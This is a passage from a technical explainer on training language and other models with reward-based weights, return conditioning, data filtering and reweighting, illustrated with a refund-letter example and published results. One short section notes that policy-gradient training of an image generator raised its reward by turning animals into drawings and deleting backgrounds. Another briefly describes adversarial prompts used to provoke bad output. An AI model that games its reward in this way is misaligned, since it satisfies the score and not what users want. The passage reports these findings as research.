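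Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem by estimating the value of each step and combining steps from different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the difference with a simulated point that had to reach a goal surrounded by a penalty zone. The data came from a random walk, which nearly always lost more in the zone than it gained at the goal. Return-conditioned policies never scored above zero. They did much better when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though one dynamic-programming method still beat them. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, dynamic-programming methods ranked lower, and a Decision Transformer did best.

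*Imitating Past Successes Can Be Very Suboptimal* (2022), by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, proves that in general, imitation labelled with outcomes can lower the expected reward. Here, the request for 5 reduces the mean refund from 0.75 to 0.50. The paper also gives a modified version that guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Repeating the original procedure does not remove the problem. A 2022 paper on upside-down reinforcement learning by Štrupl, Schmidhuber and others describes a very simple random environment in which repeated rounds of labelling and training diverge from the best policy. Reward-weighted regression with weights proportional to the return avoids this problem in the exact setting of their earlier convergence proof.

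### Predicted worlds that are too kind

Some models generate the world's responses as well as the actions. A letter-writer trained on whole correspondences, for example, also learns to write the shop's replies, and a developer could use it to simulate what different letters would earn. If the developer weights whole correspondences by exp(refund), the weights change the replies too:

| Correspondence | Share of the data | Share at β = 1 |
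|---|---|---|
| Service desk, refund of 1 | 50% | 15% |
| Director, refund of 5 | 5% | 80% |
| Director, no refund | 45% | 5% |

In the model's simulations, 94% of director letters succeed, although the true rate is 10%. The simulated mean refund is 4.17, but the model's letters earn 0.57 from the real shop. Weighting by the refund does not prevent this, because every failed director letter gets a weight of 0 and the simulated director therefore opens every letter. That weighting moves the choice of letters in the right direction, but a developer who then used the simulations to choose a letter would always write to the director.

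Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives this effect from a standard way of turning decisions into a statistics problem. The method adds an imaginary "success" event to each step, with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Conditioning on success at every step gives a distribution over whole episodes, which determines a policy. Conditioning changes the probabilities of the world's responses as well as those of the actions. Levine explains that this amounts to assuming the agent can influence the world, with a penalty that grows with the departure from the true probabilities.

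The assumption appears in the formula for the value of an action. With r for the immediate reward and V for the value of the next situation, conditioning on success gives

value = r + log (average of exp V)

One very good possible response can dominate that average, even if disaster is far more likely. Levine's repair is to fix the world's responses at their true probabilities and optimise only the policy, which gives

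value = r + average of V

For the director letter, this lowers the value from 2.76 to 0.5. In a deterministic world, each action has one possible response, so the two formulas agree and no repair is needed.

In the letter example, the developer could train on the shop's replies without weights. The simulated director would then open one letter in ten. But the model would still address 85% of its letters to the director, because the letters are weighted by the exponential of observed refunds. The developer would need to correct the model's predictions and its choice of letters separately.

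### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Another error occurs even in imitation without any reward. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. A model trained on the expert's behaviour, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the opened box always did in the data, although the correct probability is one half.

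The expert knew where the prize was and chose accordingly, so the expert's choice was evidence of its location. The model's choice does not depend on the location, and Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence self-delusion. In the refund archive, suppose that only customers who have a receipt write "I enclose my receipt". A model that produces this sentence for a customer without a receipt will continue as though the receipt existed, perhaps adding a date and a number.

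The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which means learning from their effects but not from the fact that the model took them. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's action and o what it observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning and the corrected version give

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken that action if θ were true.

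Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines to show how much this factor matters. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third. But with ordinary conditioning, the model's own choice also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A losing play therefore doubles the odds, and the model keeps playing machine 3. In three runs of 20 plays, the conditioning model settled on the wrong machine twice, while the model that used interventions found the right one every time.

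This differs from the director example because selecting on luck can mislead even a model that knows everything about its situation, whereas self-delusion requires a hidden fact that influenced the people in the data. Both problems can occur together when a developer requests a high return. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal also gives the model false information about hidden facts. In the first shop's archive, for example, only customers with evidence received refunds of 2, so a model asked for a refund of 2 may write as though the present customer had evidence.

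To train a model to treat its actions correctly, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then asked an expert, who knew the hidden fact, what to do in the resulting situation. The training loss compared the model's prediction with the expert's answer, so an expert had to be available during training. They considered the problem open when there is only a fixed set of recordings, and argued that solving it requires assumptions about what the hidden facts might be. They expected little harm where the observations reveal the hidden fact, as when the customer writes that there is no receipt.

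### Repairs and what they require

A developer who knows each action's expected return can use it in place of the observed return in any of the earlier methods. The exponential weights are then exp(1/β) for the service desk and exp(0.5/β) for the director.

| Method | Share of director letters | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight equal to the observed refund, four rounds | 6% | Non-negative rewards and new letters every round |
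| exp(expected refund/β), β = 1 | 38% | Estimates of expected refunds |
| exp(expected refund/β), β = 0.1 | 0.7% | More precise estimates |
| Request for a positive expected advantage | 0% | Estimates that rank the letters correctly |
| Request for the average refund of a cluster | 0% | Clusters that contain no information about luck |

Advantages correct for luck only if they are calculated from expected returns. Subtracting the situation's average refund, 0.75, from the observed refunds leaves the share of director letters at 85%, because it doesn't change the ratios between the weights. Advantage-weighted regression in the form described earlier therefore corrects for differences between situations but not for luck. With expected refunds, the advantages are 0.25 for the service desk and −0.25 for the director.

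A network can learn expected returns by least squares, because the best least-squares prediction of a random quantity is its average, but it needs repeated attempts at similar actions in similar situations. A director letter's refund has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it takes about 36 such letters for the gap between 0.5 and 1 to equal two standard errors. With fewer attempts, the estimates depend more on luck. If an archive held four examples each of 20 kinds of letter, all as risky as the director letter, about seven kinds would have an average refund above 1 by chance, and a developer who weighted strongly by those averages would again be selecting for luck.

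The cluster method in the last row comes from Paster and colleagues, who call it ESPER. It replaces the return with a label that depends only on what the actor controls:

1. A network assigns each episode to a cluster. Training rewards it if the cluster helps another network predict the actions, and penalises it if the cluster helps a third network predict the world's responses.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
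3. The policy trains on all the data with this average as its label, and the developer requests a high average.

In the director example, clustering by addressee would satisfy both parts of step 1. The clusters average 1 and 0.5, so a request for 1 produces only service letters. The penalty discourages a cluster of only successful director letters, because such a cluster would help predict whether the director opens a letter.

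Paster and colleagues created three games to test the method. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the data came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, the only reward is 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an established method that learns deliberately cautious value estimates.

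| Game | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text reports only 0.2 for return conditioning in Connect Four, which contradicts its table, but ESPER does better whichever figure is right. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the five million steps made no difference to return conditioning, as the theory predicts, while ESPER came closer to its target scores.

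ESPER depends on a network that predicts the world's responses well. If its predictions are poor, luck can remain in the clusters unnoticed. Paster and colleagues also warn that training two networks against each other is sensitive to the settings used, and that results vary with the clusters found during training. Their evidence comes from three runs per game.

### How far text generation escapes

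When a language model adds a token, the next situation is the old text plus that token. If the reward also depends only on the text, as when a program checks a proof, then the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, and ε is 0 in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem.

This changes what the exponential weights achieve. In a second version of the example, a difficult legal argument takes the place of the director. Half of all letters attempt the argument, and a tenth of those complete it. Completed arguments earn a reward of 5, failed ones earn 0, and plain letters earn 1. The tilted distribution at β = 1 has the same shares as before: 15% plain letters, 80% successful arguments and 5% failed ones. But the model now writes the part that succeeds or fails, so its average reward really is 4.17. Favouring the difficult opening is justified because the same weights also make the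 model more likely to complete the argument.

But the network must be able to learn what distinguishes the successful arguments. Suppose they succeeded because the writer guessed the customer's policy number, which is different for every customer and does not appear in the complaint. The network can't learn to guess correctly, so it will often attempt the argument and usually fail. Given the information available to the model, the success was luck, even though every transition is still deterministic.

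Luck also affects the outcome whenever something other than the model supplies part of the text. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with random outcomes, since the same message can get different replies. Web searches and other tools also introduce luck for models that use them.

Restricting rewards to 0 or 1 limits the damage from luck. If success gets a higher weight than failure, an action's average weight rises with its probability of success, so luck can't reverse the ranking of two actions in the same situation. Luck can still dilute the selected data, as with the two levers earlier. If some of the correct answers were guesses, the model also learns to guess.

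Graded scores are riskier if the grader is inconsistent. Suppose a human or automated judge scores short letters consistently, but its scores for long letters have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, this noise multiplies the average weight of a long letter by exp(2), about 7.4, even if long and short letters are equally good. Scoring each letter four times and averaging the scores before taking the exponential reduces the factor to about 1.6.

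## Weights that do not measure reward

Every weight so far has been a function of the reward. Developers also weight examples to correct a skewed sample, save computation or steady the training, and much data described as unweighted has weights built into it. Any positive weight w can be written as a reward. Setting r = β log w makes exp(r/β) equal to w, so the trained model is also the optimum for a designer whose reward is r. At β = 1, a letter that appears eight times in the data then has a "reward" of log 8, about 2.1, even though the extra copies didn't improve the letter's outcome. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a weight gives a model a preference among outcomes.

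A weight that depends only on the situation, such as the extra weight on letters about washing machines, affects where a network with limited capacity makes its errors but doesn't change the target.

If the weight depends on the output, it does change the target, and the mean reward moves by

Cov(w, r) / mean of w

by the same algebra as in the proof about guidance. This covariance can be positive by accident. A weight computed from the refund still favours high refunds if customers change their habits, whereas a weight that merely happens to accompany high refunds may not.

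### Weights already in the data

A text that occurs k times in a dataset has weight k. If one of 1,000 different letters goes viral and appears 1,000 times in the dataset, while the others appear once each, the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 4. Developers usually delete duplicates for this reason. SoftDedup, a method Nan He and colleagues published in 2024, keeps them and lowers their weight.

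The mixture of sources is another weight. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) combined general text, program code and mathematical web pages in the ratio 6:3:1 for a training run on 80 billion tokens. A source's weight is its share of the mixture divided by its share of the pooled text, and it reflects someone's judgement about what the model should be good at. Developers also filter documents with rules of thumb and trained classifiers, though Lin and colleagues warn that strict filters can remove useful text and introduce biases. A quality classifier is a proxy reward with a threshold, so filtering with one does give the model a preference for text that resembles what the classifier's designers approved of.

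People also choose what to publish. Suppose the letters come from a consumer forum where customers like to show what worked. They post 5% of the angry letters, 10% of the polite ones and 40% of the documented ones. The forum then holds 44% angry, 31% polite and 25% documented letters, with a mean refund of 0.81, the same as the full archive weighted at β = 1. A model trained on the forum without weights has learned from a hidden reward, much like a model trained on the images that Midjourney's users enlarged. On a forum for entertaining rants, the covariance between posting rate and refund would probably be negative.

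### Correcting the sample

Statisticians weight examples when the sample differs from the population they care about. They use the same kind of importance weight as Qin and Springenberg, but here the weight is an example's probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sample (Byrd and Lipton, 2018, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*).

Suppose 80% of the archived letters came by email and 20% by post, but half of all customers write by post. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for emails and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for posted letters, which gives a thousand letters an effective sample size of 640. The correction raises the model's mean refund if customers who write by post tend to keep their receipts, and lowers it if they tend to be angrier. The designer would use the same weights in both cases, so the choice of weights doesn't reflect a preference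 about refunds.

The correction may also be unnecessary. If the model's input includes how each letter was sent, the weights depend only on that input. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) recounts Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 result that such weights can have no effect when the model can represent the true distribution, and that plain maximum likelihood is then the best estimator in the limit of large samples. Weights help when the model is too simple to fit that distribution everywhere.

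### Weighting what is still unlearned

A language model learns little from many of the tokens it trains on. Lin and colleagues continued training a small language model on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss, the negative log-probability, on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell notably for only 26% of them, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

Their method, from 2024, first trains a reference model on carefully chosen text. For each token it then computes the excess loss,

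current model's loss − reference model's loss = log (reference probability / current probability)

and trains only on the 60% or 70% of tokens where this is highest. In a refund letter, neither model can guess the digits of a policy number. Both give each digit a probability of 0.1, so the excess loss is 0 and the digits tend to drop out. If the reference model gives "receipt" a probability of 0.8 after "I enclose my" and the current model only 0.2, the excess loss is 1.39 and the token stays in.

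Excess loss depends on the reference model's training text, so it isn't a neutral measure of what a model can learn. If the reference model had been trained only on documented claims, it might give "disgraceful" a probability of 0.01 where the current model gives 0.2. The excess loss would be −3.0, and training would skip the word. The selection therefore favours documented claims even though the formula doesn't include refunds.

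With half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics as the reference text, a model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 38.1 on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 21.6 with ordinary training on the same web pages. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.2, against 55.8. Without a curated reference set, the average gain was at most 3.3 points. The settings differ, but this suggests that much of the benefit came from the judgment of the people who chose the reference text.

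*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the current model to measure what it has not yet learned. The training data pairs each question with a worked solution from a much larger model. Before each update, the current model attempts the question twice and a program checks its answers. The solution's weight is the share of attempts that fail (0, 0.5 or 1). This weight can be interpreted as an estimate of the solution's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. The worked solution earns 1 and the model's attempts earn p on average, so the advantage is 1 − p.

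This weight is calculated using a reward, but it depends only on the question and the state of the model. Each question has a single solution, so the weighting never gives a better solution more weight than a worse one for the same question. Any preference for correct answers comes from the earlier choice of correct solutions.

The experiment used three sizes of the Qwen3 model, each trained for one pass over 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500. GRPO, a policy-gradient method, learns from the model's own attempts, here eight per question.

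| Parameters | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Weighted by failure rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 billion | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

In the middle row, plain fine-tuning made the model worse, and the weights did little more than prevent that. Smaller updates alone don't fully explain the effect, because random weights with the same average gave the smallest model a score of only 21.4. Wen and colleagues also report gains of about five to nine points on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. The smallest model scored 15.7 there with plain fine-tuning and 20.2 with weights. Both scores are below the 25 expected from guessing, so that model's gain may come mostly from giving answers in the right format.

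Weighting by failure works badly when a worked solution is wrong, because a model that answers correctly keeps failing the check and the bad solution keeps its full weight. Wen and colleagues state that the method assumes good solutions and a reliable checker.

### Weighting by the model's own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, does nearly the reverse and gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely. Let m be the current probability of the correct next token. By the chain rule,

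∇ log m = (1/m) ∇m

so ordinary fine-tuning follows the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, which makes unlikely tokens count heavily. DFT multiplies each token's log-likelihood gradient by m, treated as a constant. The two factors cancel and leave ∇m. DFT therefore raises the sum of the correct tokens' probabilities, where ordinary fine-tuning raises the sum of their logarithms. The sum of probabilities is also the number of tokens the model would get right on average if it guessed each one once, given the true text before it. In that sense DFT is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for each matching token.

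A network computes the probabilities from a score for every possible token. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − m, where m is that token's probability, and DFT raises it in proportion to m(1 − m). For a token at probability 0.9, these values are 0.10 and 0.09, so DFT differs little from ordinary fine-tuning. For a token at 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.0099. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore raises the unlikely token's score about ten times as strongly as the likely token's, while DFT raises it about one-ninth as strongly.

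DFT also changes the optimum. If the letter-writer picks a kind of letter in one step, DFT maximises Σ p(x) m(x), which is highest when all the probability is on the most common kind. The model would write only angry letters, and its mean refund would fall from 0.35 to 0. With the angry letters filtered out of the data, it would write only polite requests and its mean refund would be 1.00, less than the 1.17 from plain training on the same letters. DFT therefore trains a model to favour what is typical of the data, regardless of whether it succeeds. This can still help in mathematics, where the most common continuation in a set of correct solutions is usually sound.

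Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

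The gains are large, but the test favors the method. Wu and colleagues sampled answers from each model's full distribution, where one unlucky token can spoil a long solution. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer tokens will score higher on this test even if it is no better at mathematics. Comparing each model's most likely answers would help separate this effect from any improvement in mathematical ability.

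DFT can also be used with filtering. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on its own correct answers, it scored 35.4 with DFT and 24.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 32.0 for GRPO. The reward came from the filter, and DFT concentrated the model's probability on the answers that passed.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, DFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%. DFT hardly trains on tokens that the model gives a low probability, such as those stating a fact it doesn't know.

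Wen's group gives more weight to questions the model fails, and Wu's group gives more weight to tokens the model is confident about, yet both beat ordinary fine-tuning. These approaches are compatible because a question can be hard for a model even though most tokens in its solution are predictable, and a low-probability token can be an arbitrary choice of wording. Wu and colleagues found that after DFT the least likely tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Weighting by the probability of the whole solution, as their derivation first suggests, left the average at 15.8, no better than before training.

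A gentler variant limits how fast probabilities can change. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to that under a slightly older copy of the model, and drops the token from the update once the ratio passes 1.28. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way scored about the same in mathematics as with ordinary fine-tuning (35.9 against 36.8) but kept much more of its other abilities. Its instruction-following score fell from 78.1 to 69.8, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 33.5.

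### Accuracy where decisions depend on it

A world model predicts what happens after each action, and a developer can use it to improve a policy without further trials. Maximum likelihood fits it best to the most frequent transitions, which may not be the ones that matter for choosing actions. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, bound the error that a wrong world model causes in the policy gradient, and find that minimising the bound amounts to weighted maximum likelihood. The weight of a transition at time t is

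γ^t × ρ × Σ ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖

The discount γ, a number below 1, lowers the weight of later steps. The importance weight ρ is larger when the current policy is more likely to produce the episode so far. The sum runs over the actions up to time t and measures how much a small change in the policy's parameters would alter their probabilities, so it is zero where such a change would have no effect.

The first test was a grid of 25 squares in which the movement commands work normally in one half and in reverse in the other. The world model received only the command, not the position, so it could not be right about both halves. The policy's behaviour in the lower half was already fixed, but maximum likelihood still fitted the model to both halves in proportion to how often each was visited. The weighted fit ignored the lower half and learned the upper one. Policies trained with the weighted model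 did better than those from maximum likelihood for every amount of data tried. The weighted fit also did better in a simulated minigolf game with 50 recorded episodes and on a swimming robot with 100.

These weights depend on the situation and the action but never on how the world responded. They therefore don't make the predictions too optimistic, as happened when weighting whole correspondences by the refund produced a simulated director who opened every letter. With unlimited capacity, a world model trained with these weights would match the world's true behavior.

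Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the likelihood altogether. D'Oro and colleagues describe it as minimising the error that the model causes in the calculation of values. For one action, this error is essentially

| Σ p(o) V(o) − Σ m(o) V(o) |

where o is a possible response and V its value. If a simulated shop signs its replies with the wrong name, the error is zero. If it doubles the director's chance of opening a letter from 10% to 20%, the error is 0.5. But a simulator in which the director always pays exactly 0.5 also has zero error, although no customer ever received 0.5. Such a model is accurate enough for choosing between letters by their average refund, and wrong for a customer who cares about the risk.

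### Networks that fit every example

Evidence suggests that weights may stop mattering altogether for large networks. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the networks predicted the favoured class more often. After 1,000 passes over the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer depended clearly on the weights, and networks trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

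The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Let z be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. Once an example is comfortably right, its loss is close to exp(−z), and a weight w turns this into

w exp(−z) = exp(−(z − log w))

A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the example's lead by log 256, about 5.5. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores, so the lead grows without limit and a fixed shift of 5.5 becomes negligible. For linear networks, earlier theory had shown that the boundary between the classes approaches the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally describes how the effect of the weights fades.

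Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied training before the effect of the weights fades. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights that compensated for the imbalance, it learned all the distinctions together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same solution, and the weights change only the order of learning.

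In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect of weighting, because it stops the scores from growing. Removing examples had a lasting effect, but giving them a small weight did not. In the formula, a weight of zero shifts the lead by an infinite amount, which growth in the scores cannot offset. Filtering should therefore avoid this problem even when exponential weighting doesn't.

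A classifier can assign a probability of one to the label of every training image at once, but a generative model that writes letters from a blank page has to divide a total probability of one among all the letters. Even if it memorises the archive and can write nothing else, the weighted likelihood is highest when it reproduces each letter in proportion to that letter's weight. At β = 0.5, 52% of its letters would still be documented claims.

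The protection weakens when the model writes in reply to a prompt. If every complaint in the archive is unique, a large enough network can learn to answer each with its recorded letter, at a probability near one. It then fits good and bad letters equally well regardless of their weights, just as the classifier fits its cats and dogs. Its replies to new complaints could then be nearly independent of the weights.

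In practice, how soon the weights lose their effect matters more than whether they eventually do. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune it for three or four passes, but the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Weights changed the results for Wen and colleagues, who used a single pass, and for Lin and colleagues, whose main runs lasted about as long. These runs are too short to show whether the effect would have survived longer training. The risk is greatest for a developer who makes many passes over a small set of prompted examples, some of them bad, and relies on low weights to keep the model from learning the bad ones.

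## Measured comparisons with unweighted training

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared most of these methods on language models. They trained models from scratch with plain maximum likelihood and with five objectives that use a reward: reward conditioning, filtering, reward-weighted regression (RWR), advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and unlikelihood training. Unlikelihood training maximizes the likelihood of passages above a reward threshold and lowers the probability of each token in passages below it. Every model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Both numbers are tiny by today's standards.

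They used three rewards:

- For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was offensive, and the reward was minus that probability. The text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text.
- For personal data, the reward was minus the number of names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character.
- For code style, the reward was minus the number of breaches per character of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python. The data were 1.5 million Python files.

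They then drew 4,096 samples from each finished model and scored them with the same classifier or checker that had supplied the rewards, so a model that had learned to fool the classifier would have scored well. To measure capability, they estimated each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a far larger model, and ran several benchmarks. The divergence measure somewhat favours plain training, because GPT-3 was also trained without reward labels or weights.

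Conditioning cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13, with little loss of capability. The conditioned models were slightly better than the plain ones at predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning, they also came closer than any other method's models to the plain models' performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing bad output on every task, but it reduced capability more than any other method on the personal-data and code-style tasks. The filtered models were trained on the remaining documents several times to reach the same total number of tokens.

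RWR and AWR reduced bad output only slightly and lost a significant amount of capability. Code generation was a partial exception. On HumanEval, where a model has to write programs that pass tests, RWR and AWR did at least as well as conditioning, but plain training still beat both. Filtering was the only method to match plain training, which it did when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

An adversarial test gave similar results. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, write prompts likely to provoke bad output, and used the most successful ones as examples for the next round. Conditioning and filtering were generally the most robust over ten rounds, but unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. None of the models was safe from the attacks, which were still getting more effective in the tenth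 round.

### Feedback throughout or only at the end

Developers usually train a language model on all the text first and add a reward afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tested this order by training models without a reward on 50% or 90% of the text, then switching to a reward-based objective for the rest. On personal data, where a lower score is better, conditioning from the start scored 0.0013. The best late-feedback runs scored 0.0018 when the switch came at 50% and 0.0023 when it came at 90%. The difference was larger under attack. A model conditioned throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-conditioned model had after one.

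Part of the gap may come from the switch itself, because a late-conditioned model has to learn the new "good" and "bad" tokens. Its output got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of training after they were introduced, about a third of the shorter run. Still, a tenth of the training budget is much more than ordinary fine-tuning used in the examples the paper cites, which ranged from 0.1% to 1.6%.

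They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty late in training, but left it out because it was not competitive with the supervised methods. Developers have since achieved a lot with reinforcement learning on language models, so the poor result probably had more to do with the very small models, or the tuning, than with the method.

Labelling during pretraining has been used on larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention Google's PaLM 2, also from 2023, whose developers added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining text and got good results on toxicity. Later comparisons, such as Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, use small curated datasets, so they don't test whether feedback belongs in pretraining.

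### How strong were the weights?

The settings of the 2023 runs suggest a simple reason why RWR did so little, though nobody in that study tested it. On toxicity the reward lies between −1 and 0, and the chosen temperature was β = 1. The weights exp(r/β) therefore lie between 0.37 and 1. A sentence that the classifier is certain is toxic still counts more than a third as much as a spotless one, so weighting can make toxic sentences at most 2.7 times rarer relative to clean ones. Starting from 0.0141, even a perfectly trained model could hardly have scored below 0.0141/2.72, or about 0.005. (This is rough, because the weights apply to sentences and the scores to short samples of text.)

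On personal data, β was 10, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, a 50-character sentence containing one phone number has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of exp(−0.002), or 0.998.

Conditioning, by contrast, selected strictly. Its settings put the toxicity limit for a "good" sentence at roughly 0.0006, and asking for "good" in principle removes everything above that limit. The comparison was therefore between strict selection and very mild weighting, and the mild weighting did worse. At β = 0.1, a certainly toxic sentence would have had 1/22,000 of the weight of a clean one, and the ranking might have been different. However, Korbak and colleagues chose β by its effect on both bad output and capability, so any stronger weights among the candidates must have done worse overall.

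Mild weights don't explain the loss of capability. When all weights lie between 0.37 and 1, the effective sample size is at least 79% of the real one, whatever the mix of sentences, so weighting loses little data. Batch size may explain the loss on the toxicity task, where RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024 and plain training used batches of 64. RWR and AWR therefore made only a sixteenth as many updates on the same text. But on the personal data task, RWR used the same batch size and learning rate as plain training, so with weights as flat as the formula implies, the two models should be nearly identical. If RWR lost capability there too, the experiment probably didn't use the stated formula or settings.

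### Images

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) compared RWR with policy gradients for image generators in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, over repeated rounds of generating images, scoring them and training. One reward favoured images whose compressed files were small, and another favoured those whose compressed files were large. The third was the beauty rating predicted by a model trained on 176,000 human ratings. The prompts were names of animals.

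Black and colleagues tested two forms of RWR, one with exponential weights and one that filtered at a threshold. They plotted average reward against the number of images scored, and policy gradients did clearly better than RWR on all three rewards. The two forms of RWR did about equally well, which suggests that the shape of the weight made little difference here.

According to Black and colleagues, the gap arises because the arguments for RWR rely on log m(x), the log-probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model doesn't supply. Training instead minimises a squared error in removing noise, which corresponds only to a lower bound on log m(x). They conclude that weighting this error by reward is not theoretically justified and optimises the reward "only very approximately".

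The objection applies only to imperfect training. The identity for weighted training also holds for the denoising loss, so a network that minimised the weighted loss perfectly would still generate samples from the tilted distribution. But an imperfect round of training is no longer guaranteed to increase the mean reward, because raising a bound on the likelihood doesn't necessarily raise the likelihood.

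Their policy-gradient method avoids the bound by treating each denoising step as an action. Each step adds Gaussian noise to a predicted image, so the step's probability has an exact formula. The method multiplies the gradient of each step's log-probability by the reward for the finished image.

However, this changes both the likelihood and the use of the reward, replacing the exponential of the reward with the reward itself. Later work suggests that the likelihood is a smaller part of the problem. Fan and colleagues' repeated reward weighting in 2025 and Xue and colleagues' signed advantages in 2026 both raised rewards effectively without exact likelihoods, though neither experiment repeats the 2023 comparison.

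The 2023 comparison also judged the methods by reward alone. Policy-gradient training raised the predicted beauty score by turning natural-looking animals into drawings, and made files smaller by removing the backgrounds. Black and colleagues left over-optimisation to future work, so some of the policy gradients' advantage in reward may come from changes that a user wouldn't want.

In a further experiment with policy gradients, they rewarded pictures that matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never got some of these prompts right, so training on one of those alone would have given it no successes to reinforce. It improved because it was also learning from prompts with other animals and activities. This generalization across prompts loosens the support limit in real networks, and it should help weighted training in the same way.

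### Robots that practise

A robot can keep collecting data, and many of its attempts fail, so there is much more for a reward to sort out than in web text. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence used advantage conditioning to improve a robot policy on laundry, cardboard boxes and espresso. The policy's vision-language model has 4 billion parameters. The training method, called RECAP, goes as follows:

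1. Train a value network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations to predict how long the robot still needs to finish the task, with failure counting as a very long time.
2. Train the policy on the same demonstrations, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input, depending on whether an action's estimated advantage exceeds a threshold for that task.
3. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with the label fixed at positive.
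4. Let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
5. Fine-tune the value network and the policy on everything collected for the task so far, counting every human correction as positive, and go back to step 4.

Step 5 always starts from the models of steps 1 and 2. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds.

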